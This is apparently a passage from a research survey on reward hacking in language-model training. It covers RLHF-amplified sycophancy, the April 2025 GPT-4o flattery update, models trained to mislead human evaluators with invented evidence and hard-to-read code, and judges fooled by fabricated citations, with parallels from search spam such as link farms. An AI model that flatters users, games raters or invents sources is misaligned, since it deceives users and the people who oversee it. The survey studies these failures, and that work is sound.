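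$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

With α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along p. The same edit works on models that favour long answers and on models that penalize them, because the direction does not have to mean "longer is better". When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to a question, the edit reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved length-controlled win rates for four of the five models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

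After the edit for hedging, each reward model preferred direct wording on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and hedged wording where it had not. The original models evidently held some information about their own reliability, which their general bias against hedging had hidden. Too strong an edit destroys that information. Removing the preference for high stated confidence raised the correlation between the confidence label a reward model favoured and the correctness of its choice from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

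A different approach is to keep changing what the judge looks for. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories, with a language model scoring each story against a fixed list of criteria. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model showed no consistent improvement. In the method they propose, the judge compares stories in pairs and starts with a single criterion. Every 100 steps it receives a new criterion, which counts for half of the reward until the next one arrives. On their main test, the model trained this way won 73.9% of comparisons with the starting model, while the model trained on the fixed list won 57.5%. Human readers preferred stories from the model trained with changing criteria over the starting model's stories 70.5% of the time.

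## Sycophancy and other effects of rewarding approval

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It depends on the user, unlike a preference for bold type, which a reward model can apply whoever asks the question. "You're right" is a good reply only if the user is right, so a scorer has to compare the answer with both the user's claim and the facts. This is hard when the judge is the user, or somebody who judges as the user would, because people with a false belief usually think that an answer confirming it is correct and that a correction is wrong. They may also find the correction unwelcome.

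### How optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a policy agree more often with false beliefs. The ideal solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

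A smaller β (a weaker KL penalty) means harder optimization. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief in a share p of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Optimization then changes the share that agree by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

where m₁ is the average of e^{r/β} over the agreeing answers and m₀ is its average over the correcting ones. If the model agrees 20% of the time, agreeing answers score 1.0, correcting answers score 0.5 and β is 0.5, the share rises to about 40%. At β = 0.1 it rises to 97%. A model that starts out agreeing only 0.1% of the time rises to about 0.3% at β = 0.5, because the factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the model almost always gives the same kind of answer.

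Hard optimization depends on the highest scores, so it can increase sycophancy even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.6, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.4 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 1.4. Agreeing answers then average 0.5. Under light optimization (β = 1), agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. Under harder optimization (β = 0.2), it rises to 59%, and almost all the agreeing answers are the persuasive kind. A developer who tested only light optimization would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

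In experiments on several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favour agreement on some prompts, and that this gap in reward predicts which way the policy's behaviour moves. Optimization can only amplify a preference that the reward already contains. For a reward model trained on human comparisons, that preference would have to come from the people who made the comparisons or from what the model learned from their choices.

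### Agreement in preference data

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

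The researchers looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human preferences. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on these features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers.

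Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the bias, because the plain corrections gave no explanation, whereas the sycophantic answers were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Against corrections that explained the mistake, the sycophantic answers usually scored lower, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery can't explain their choices, because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves. They had no internet access, and the false answer was sometimes better argued.

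Picking the answer this reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model increased both biased feedback and repeated mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. These results fit the calculation above, in which the same reward can reduce or increase agreement depending on the starting model and how strongly training optimizes for the reward.

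Agreement is often the right response, but Sharma's regression did not separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to label the validity of each user's claim and how much each answer agreed with it. They applied this to three sets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues used; Chatbot Arena votes; and Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries. The last three columns give the percentage of pairs in which people chose the answer that agreed more with the user's claim, minus the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less.

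| Dataset | More agreeable answer chosen (%) | Less agreeable answer chosen (%) | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 24.9 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 19.8 | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. Its voters strongly favoured answers that validated moral or interpersonal claims the grader judged invalid. One would expect this when people judge answers to their own claims, though the three datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions.

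If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model can predict people's choices fairly well by learning to reward agreement. It may then also reward agreement with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train a reward model to test it.

### Wrong answers that persuade evaluators

Approval can mislead even when the judge has no stake in the answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks, then paid people to find the mistakes. In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had access to the passage and three minutes to judge the answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

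The researchers used ordinary rewards. For question answering, they trained one reward model on human judgments from the same task and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the policy when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually write only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong answers approved, before and after (%) |
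|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments on the same task | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% on questions with two options is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The evaluators did make an effort, using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the starting model.

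When answering questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers were no longer self-contradictory. When writing programs, it produced tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, which the code passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote.

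When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. This suggests the reward was the cause, since the training method was otherwise the same. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the effect may differ in size in other settings. But the time limit may be realistic, since people who rate chatbot answers rarely spend even three minutes on one.

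### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

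OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

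A small calculation shows how this can happen without a fault in the primary reward. Suppose that reward gives a correction 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of w and the primary reward has the rest, the correction leads by

$$0.3\,(1-w) - 0.5\,w \;=\; 0.3 - 0.8\,w$$

At w = 0.3 the correction still wins. Once w passes 0.375, the flattering answer wins, although neither score has changed.

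OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Since such trials track thumbs ratings among other things, this check shared a weakness with the new reward. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

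OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to let volunteers try some models first. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is its own early assessment, and the company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward. The case is therefore weaker evidence about cause than Wen's experiment, but it involves a product with 500 million weekly users.

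### Sycophancy in later models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also made the most recent broad measurement. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement and sent them to 14 models. The newest included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, all of which now have successors. The models agreed inappropriately in between 0.18% and 47.88% of their answers, depending on the model, so training a chatbot does not inevitably make it sycophantic. They gave in more often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34.2% on average) than to open-minded ones (14.0%). These rates will be higher than in ordinary use because the messages were meant to provoke sycophancy.

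Placing a short profile of the user directly before the message raised average sycophancy by 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. So information about the user can increase a model's sycophancy after training has ended. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

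The same researchers tested one possible cause in training. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions still rewarded it outright, such as those for social harmony, which told the judge to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained for 1,000 steps on instructions that emphasized a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for instructions that emphasized the opposite and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the first two rates grew steadily during training and appeared for all 20 values, but the researchers had chosen those values because they seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasizing the value sometimes led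 to more inappropriate agreement than emphasizing its opposite and sometimes to less.

### Clicks as a measure of approval

Search engines have long treated clicks as a sign of approval and used them to rank pages. In an internal presentation, Google described a click as the user's answer to the question of which result is best. Evidence in United States v. Google, the antitrust case over Google Search, showed how much the company relied on clicks. Its Navboost system records which pages people clicked after each query and uses 13 months of this data to adjust the ranking.

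Google's engineers knew that clicks were a proxy. In *Unified Click Prediction*, a slide deck that became public as a trial exhibit in 2023, the engineer Eric Lehman warned that ranking by clicks alone would promote click-bait and push down official pages. But Google could predict clicks extremely well, and the speaker notes sum up the situation as "Wrong thing to do, but really, really good at it." The deck therefore recommends boosting the results people are likely to click and then patching the problems with quality and relevance.

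Click data was attractive because there was so much of it. Lehman's example is pages with "dvm" (doctor of veterinary medicine) in the title, which ranked too low for queries beginning with "dr". Google had a couple of relevant examples in its human ratings and about a million in its click data. Testing on new queries largely prevented overfitting, but even a system that predicts clicks perfectly can rank click-bait first.

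Site owners can exploit clicks in two ways. They can create false approval through click fraud, by paying people or running programs to search for a phrase and click a chosen result. They can also use a misleading title to win real clicks from people who expect something else. According to Near Media's *Clicks Do Impact Rankings, TikTok-Google Search, Yelp Reviews Survey*, Lehman testified that Google avoided saying clearly whether it used clicks, for fear that people would try to influence rankings.

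Even genuine clicks need correcting, because people click the top results more often whatever they contain. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doc* (2025) quotes a trial exhibit, according to which an early signal (the share of showings that led to a click) had this bias and Google developed an adjustment. A simple adjustment is to compare each page with the average for its position. If the first result usually gets clicks from 30% of searchers and the fifth from 5%, a page in fifth place with 8% is doing better for its position than a page in first place with 24%.

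Search engines use what searchers do after a click to estimate whether the page satisfied them. The notes of the 2025 call with Google engineer HJ Kim, which the US Department of Justice published as a court exhibit, define the click signal as how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results. This signal works well against misleading titles, because a searcher who wants an omelet recipe and lands on a sales page will probably leave within seconds. It is less reliable when a page answers a question at a glance, since a satisfied visitor may also leave quickly.

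Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), another exhibit, describes how engineers interpret such behaviour. The logs contain no explicit judgments, so engineers start with a small amount of data in which people have said which results are good. They look at how searchers behave with those results and use the patterns to interpret the rest of the logs. The patterns are only statistical. If somebody clicks three results, for example, the most likely explanation is that all three were bad.

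### Ratings from a chatbot's users

User logs have a clear advantage over the words on a page because site owners don't write them. An owner can add "omelet" to a page a hundred times for free, but needs a hundred searchers, or convincing imitations of them, to get a hundred clicks. A policy in training doesn't write its users' ratings either, and it can't hire people to press the thumbs-up button, so click fraud has no direct counterpart in ordinary reward training. Groups of users could still rate answers dishonestly, though.

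The misleading title does have a counterpart in chatbots, and it is harder to detect. A searcher who clicks on a misleading title soon sees the page behind it and can go back to the other results. A chatbot's answer has no separate page behind it. The policy doesn't control who rates the answer, but it writes everything that person reads before rating it. If the answer includes an invented statistic, the rest of the conversation may not expose it, and the user may give a thumbs-up.

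Later behaviour can reveal problems that the first rating missed, as it does in search. For example, a user whose program crashes may come back and complain. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction relies on signals of this kind. But a user who hears that a weak poem is brilliant, or that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, may never find out otherwise. Time on a web page has the same limitation, because a reader who believes a false article has no reason to leave it early.

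### Separate scores for accuracy and tone

Sycophancy is a property of the whole answer in relation to the user. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested scored complete answers, as did the rewards in Wen's experiment, and OpenAI describes rating GPT-4o's responses rather than their parts. Because a single score at the end was enough to produce the problem, these studies are not evidence that token-level scoring is at fault.

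Finer labels might help where raters can recognize an error but let a pleasant tone outweigh it. If raters score accuracy separately, a developer can see that an answer is warm but wrong, which a single rating would hide. Adding the accuracy and tone scores together would again let tone make up for errors, as in the calculation for GPT-4o. A developer could avoid this by giving no credit for tone to any answer that falls below a set level of accuracy.

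A tone score alone can also reward agreement, as the instructions for social harmony did. A 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Scoring warmth phrase by phrase would also allow the exploits described in earlier sections, since a policy could earn the reward again with each compliment.

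Finer labels do not give raters knowledge they lack, so a rater who believes an invented statistic will mark that sentence as accurate. Judging one claim at a time might still make checking easier, particularly when raters have the source, as Wen's evaluators had the passages. Wen and colleagues collected only verdicts on whole answers and left open whether raters who gave finer feedback would be harder to persuade in this way.

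Some sycophantic answers contain no false sentences. A user who asks about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant might get an accurate list of the restaurant's strengths, with nothing about how they could lose the money. Every sentence would pass an accuracy check, and there would be no sentence to penalize for the missing warning. Only a judge who considers the whole answer and knows what it should have included can penalize the omission.

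Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the whole answer's reward when the answer agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop such agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. In the first example above, it would be 0.5, the full difference between the two scores. To apply the penalty, a developer must know which of the user's beliefs are false.

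## Links and other signals of authority

A judge who can't tell whether a claim is true can still ask who vouches for it. Search engineers took this approach in the late 1990s, when the words on a page had become poor evidence of its quality. *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described the prototype of Google and reported that in November 1997 only one of the top four commercial search engines returned its own page in the top ten results for its own name. A page's author could stuff it with keywords, but links to the page usually came from other people's sites. Scholars already used citation counts to judge the importance of academic papers, and Brin and Page extended the idea to links.

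### PageRank and link farms

PageRank gives a page p the score

$$PR(p) = \frac{1-c}{N} + c\sum_{q \to p} \frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

where the sum covers every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages on the web, and c is the damping factor, usually 0.85. Brin and Page print the first term as 1 − c, but the scores add up to one, as they say, only with the division by N. They explain the score by imagining a surfer who clicks links at random and now and then gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. A link is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score and few other links.

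A spammer can't make a popular site link to a page, but can create new pages that do. In a simple link farm, k pages link only to a target, and the target links back to each of them. Let t be the target's score and f the score of each farm page. If no outside page links to the farm,

$$f = \frac{1-c}{N} + \frac{c\,t}{k}, \qquad t = \frac{1-c}{N} + c\,k f$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

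$$t = \frac{1-c}{N} + \frac{ck(1-c)}{N} + c^2 t$$

Moving the last term to the left and dividing both sides by 1 − c², which equals (1 − c)(1 + c), leaves

$$t = \frac{1+ck}{(1+c)N}$$

With c = 0.85 and k = 100, the target scores 86/(1.85N), or about 46.5/N. Each farm page scores (0.15 + 0.85 × 46.5/100)/N, or about 0.545/N. Substituting this into the equation for the target gives (0.15 + 85 × 0.545)/N, which is again about 46.5/N.

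| Arrangement | Target's score, multiplied by N |
|---|---|
| No incoming links | 0.15 |
| 100 farm pages, no links back | 12.9 |
| 100 farm pages, with links back | 46.5 |
| Two farms of 100 pages whose targets link only to each other | 86.0 |

The links back matter because they return the target's score to the farm pages, which send most of it to the target again. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) proved that no other arrangement of k pages gives a single target a higher score. The last row of the table follows from the paper's formula for two cooperating spammers, who both gain if they link their targets to each other and drop the links back to the farm pages.

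A link farm concentrates score on its target page without creating any. The 101 pages in the example have a total score of 101/N, exactly the average for that many pages, but nearly half of it is on the target. Every farm page, from the first to the hundredth, adds about 0.46/N to the target's score, just as every repetition of a word adds the same amount under raw counting. Only time and the cost of domains and hosting limit the farm's size.

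Links from outside the farm raise the target's score far more than links from farm pages. If the spammer places a link to the target on a page with a score of 100/N and ten links in total, the target's score rises by about 30.6/N, as much as it would from 67 more farm pages. This made other people's message boards and blog comments attractive to spammers.

### TrustRank

Brin and Page had suggested that having the bored surfer jump to a chosen page or group of pages, instead of a random one, would make the ranking very hard to manipulate. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed a method that works this way. A person checks a small set of pages, called seeds, and the surfer jumps only to the good ones. Trust then spreads through links, on the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones, and weakens with each step.

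The effect on a link farm is easy to calculate. Farm pages are not seeds, so the term (1 − c)/N disappears from both equations:

$$f = \frac{c\,t}{k}, \qquad t = c\,k f = c^2 t$$

The only solution is t = 0, however many pages the farm has. If outside links bring an amount λ of trust to the target, its score is cλ/(1 − c²), which doesn't depend on the number of pages, k, either. Making more pages no longer helps, so the spammer has to get links from sites that have trust.

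Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on the 31 million sites in AltaVista's index as of August 2003. They looked for seeds from which a surfer could reach many other sites, but many of the top candidates were spam, because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites. The researchers therefore kept only sites listed in a major web directory, examined 1,250 by hand and chose 178. Each belonged to an identifiable institution, such as a university, government body or company.

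The researchers compared PageRank and TrustRank by dividing the sites into 20 groups, from highest to lowest score, and sampling each group. In the PageRank groups, spam made up almost 20% of the second-highest and reached 50% in the ninth and tenth. The top five TrustRank groups, which were the same sizes, contained virtually no spam. One of the researchers judged the sampled sites, which took weeks and may have introduced some bias.

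Spammers could already obtain trusted links by posting on unmoderated message boards and by building "honey pots", pages that offer something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, along with hidden links to spam. A honey pot takes more work than a farm page because it has to attract links from real people. TrustRank also disadvantaged some honest sites. More than 13 million sites in the index had no incoming links, so they received no trust unless somebody had picked them as seeds.

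### Nofollow and manual penalties

Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced a label, rel="nofollow", that blog software could add automatically to any link posted by a visitor. Google would give labelled links, including honest ones, no credit in its rankings, and MSN Search and Yahoo supported the plan. In the equations, a labelled comment contributes nothing to λ.

The nofollow label removed the reward for comment spam but didn't make it harder to post. In *rel=“nofollow”*, a blog post published the day before the label was announced, Willison (2005) mentions Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on in the hope of reaching undefended sites. Willison was more optimistic, provided the main software makers adopted the label. Spammers who needed links that still counted in search rankings could also pay site owners to place them in ordinary pages, where software would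 not add the label.

Paid links led to the best-known manual penalty. In February 2011 the *New York Times* reported that J. C. Penney, an American department store chain, had for months ranked first or near the top for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". A search consultant asked by the newspaper to investigate found 2,015 pages with links to the store in phrases such as "casual dresses", many on sites unrelated to clothes. The wording mattered because Google treats a link's text as a description of the page it leads to, as Brin and Page had proposed. Google then lowered the store's rankings by hand, and within about two hours Penney fell from first to 68th for "living room furniture". The company denied authorizing the links and dismissed its search consultants.

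For an established store, losing its place in Google's results is expensive. But the links had worked through the Christmas season, and Google imposed the penalty only after a newspaper investigated.

### Penguin

In April 2012, Google announced an algorithm that would lower the rankings of sites that broke its guidelines, for example through keyword stuffing or link schemes (Google, 2012). It noticeably affected about 3.1% of queries in English and 5% in Polish, where spam was more common. Google did not disclose which signals the algorithm used. The update became known as Penguin, and it mostly hit sites with too many low-quality incoming links, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012). A new version followed in May 2013 and affected 2.3% of English-language queries in the United States, according to *Penguin 2.0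 rolled out today* (Cutts, 2013).

Early versions of Penguin lowered the rankings of whole sites, and a site that removed its bad links had to wait for the next update to recover. By 2016, according to Search Engine Journal, the last update was more than 700 days old. Penalizing a site for its incoming links also gave its rivals a way to harm it, since anyone can link to any site. In October 2012 Google introduced a tool that let site owners disown links they didn't want.

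Illyes (2016), in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm*, announced that Penguin would run in real time and devalue spam instead of lowering the whole site's ranking. Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time* quotes Google's explanation that the new version worked at a finer level than whole sites but was not limited to single pages.

The two versions impose different costs on sites that buy links. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a set of links costs $1,000 and brings in $5,000 of sales if it works, and that Google catches half of the buyers. If Google only ignores the links it catches, buying them earns $1,500 on average. If a site that gets caught also loses $10,000 of ordinary sales, buying them loses $3,500 on average. A site built only for spam has no ordinary sales to lose, so it earns $1,500 on average either way. To make the links unprofitable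 just by ignoring them, Google would have to catch more than 80% of buyers.

Some link builders responded to stricter enforcement with guest posts, which are articles offered to other people's blogs in return for a link. In January 2014 Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, wrote that this practice had become too spammy to rely on. A guest post takes more work than a farm page, since somebody has to write it and a blog owner has to accept it.

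### Citations and expert language in answers

Ordinary reward training has no equivalent of an incoming link, because the reward model reads only a prompt and an answer, and the policy wrote the whole answer. A citation in the answer resembles a link, but a judge that favors citations rewards the text that contains them, whereas PageRank rewards the page that receives a link. Some search methods also gave pages a "hub score" for linking to good pages, which Gyöngyi and colleagues mention as one reason spammers copied directories.

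Forging a citation takes almost no effort. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of biases in language-model judges, used a single prompt to have a model make up a surname, an initial, a year between 1990 and 2024, a book title containing the right keywords and a page number.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well such forgeries work. For questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, they paired a plain correct answer with a wrong one that included invented citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon. Three language models judged 500 pairs. In other tests, the wrong answers had confident wording or professional formatting instead. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer.

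| Judge | Invented citations | Invented citations, with a warning | Invented citations, after self-critique | Confident wording | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 92.8 | 91.2 |

Invented authority misled every judge far more than confident wording or formatting did, and Gemma did no better than chance. Hard questions alone probably don't explain these errors, because the judges did well on the test of confident wording, which drew on the same benchmark. However, the wrong answers combined citations with jargon, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models are also biased toward jargon.

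When Claude was the judge, warning it about this kind of bias before it read the answers corrected 62 of its 106 mistakes. Asking it to criticize its own verdict afterwards corrected only 28. In these critiques, Claude typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), adding genuine references from reputable sources to the end of answers did not raise their scores from GPT-4o mini. The judge often marked the references as unnecessary and lowered the score. The results may differ because these references covered a broad topic and stood apart from the answer, whereas Yin and colleagues worked their citations into the claims. A policy in training would sample both kinds, and training would reinforce whichever kind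 the judge scored higher.

Language models also seem to respond more to the presence of a citation than to its quality. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models with about 220,000 prompts that combined true and false claims with real and invented citations. Any citation, real or invented, increased the rate of hallucination (false or made-up content), while the prestige of the cited journal or conference made hardly any difference. The models were answering prompts, not scoring other answers, so this is only indirect evidence about judges. But a judge with the same tendency would be easier to exploit than PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important pages.

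### Reward training and invented citations

If judges reward citations without checking them, training might teach a policy to make them up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested for this in twelve open-weight checkpoints (saved versions of models at different stages of training), using 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training (the stages that teach a model to follow instructions and satisfy preferences) to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply after post-training but not before it, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the rise.

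Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model whose only inputs were surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations. A judge like this would reward extra citations much as a search engine that counted all links equally would reward link farms.

None of this proves that rewards caused the fabrication, and Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where making up a source was most tempting, but the data did not show this, even after three more checkpoints were added. A model might also invent sources when asked for them simply because it has learned to follow instructions. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

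### Checking citations and checking links

A search engine downloads a page before it counts the links on it, so it can record that each link exists and where it comes from. Finding out why somebody made the link is harder, because a paid link can look the same as a sincere one. A judge evaluating a citation, however, first has to find out whether the source exists.

Checking whether a source exists is difficult. To write questions that no real source could answer, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and compared the meanings of the closest matches. The comparison was strict enough to reject three of six pairs of papers that were related but different. The main study used a language model with web search to check citations, but its searches became less reliable during data collection. The model then failed to confirm some real works, which inflated the count of fabrications.

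Even a real source may not support the claim, and checking requires reading the source. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study in which Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although these tools search a database of cases before answering. Those figures include both wrong answers and answers that their cited source did not support.

A signal of authority is good evidence only while the party being scored can't easily forge it. Links were good evidence when a site had to persuade strangers to link to it, but they became weaker evidence once spammers could set up a hundred pages of their own. A policy can invent a reference in a few dozen tokens, so unchecked references have always been easy to forge.

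Developers could imitate nofollow by removing all references before the judge reads an answer. Invented references would then get no credit, but neither would genuine ones. Developers could also imitate TrustRank by giving credit only for works in a trusted database. A policy might then cite a respected paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, exploiting its reputation as comment spammers exploited a popular blog's. Finer scoring could help, because a checker can look up each citation and compare it with the sentence it is supposed to support. But a fixed reward for every citation that passes would still encourage the policy to add accurate but irrelevant ones.

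*ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a reward for finding the right source. The policy, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, receives a passage from a published paper and must identify the work its author cited. It can search for papers and read them, within a limit of five actions, and must then choose one it has retrieved. Inventing a title or adding more citations doesn't help, because the policy earns a single reward for choosing the same paper as the author. The method treats the author's choice as a proxy for the right source, so an equally good paper earns nothing, and a careless citation in the original counts as correct.

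## Are dense rewards exploited more than sparse ones?

A fair test would train the same policy twice, with the same judge and for the same length of time, and change only whether the score covers the whole answer or its parts. Hardly any published experiment does this. Most comparisons also change how the scores are combined, how accurate the judge is or how long training runs. In the experiment that comes closest, scoring smaller units sped up learning without any visible exploit. Weak judges and bad rules for combining scores caused most of the failures, and weak judges caused failures even when the policy received only one score per answer.

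### Sentence scores and whole-text scores from one judge

That experiment appears in Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. Perspective, a widely used detector, scored the text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before that sentence minus the score after it. As with the prefix differences in *RED*, the intermediate scores cancel, so both policies had the same goal and differed only in when the reward arrived.

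| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the score of the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger version of GPT-2, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing. Sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, perhaps because they indicated which part of the text was offensive.

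Perspective supplied both the reward and the final test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would score well on both. The low perplexity makes gibberish unlikely, but it would not reveal hostile ideas in polite wording. The texts were also at most 48 tokens long, which leaves little room for repetition or padding.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained T5-large to answer questions from supporting passages, using three reward models. One scored each part of a sentence for relevance, another scored each sentence for factual accuracy, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. They compared this fine-grained policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model, fitted to the same workers' preferences between whole answers. On 200 test questions, workers preferred the fine-grained policy's answer 61 times and the other policy's answer 49 times, a lead that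 chance could easily produce. The difference was clearer on specific faults, as the fine-grained policy made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant or repetitive text.

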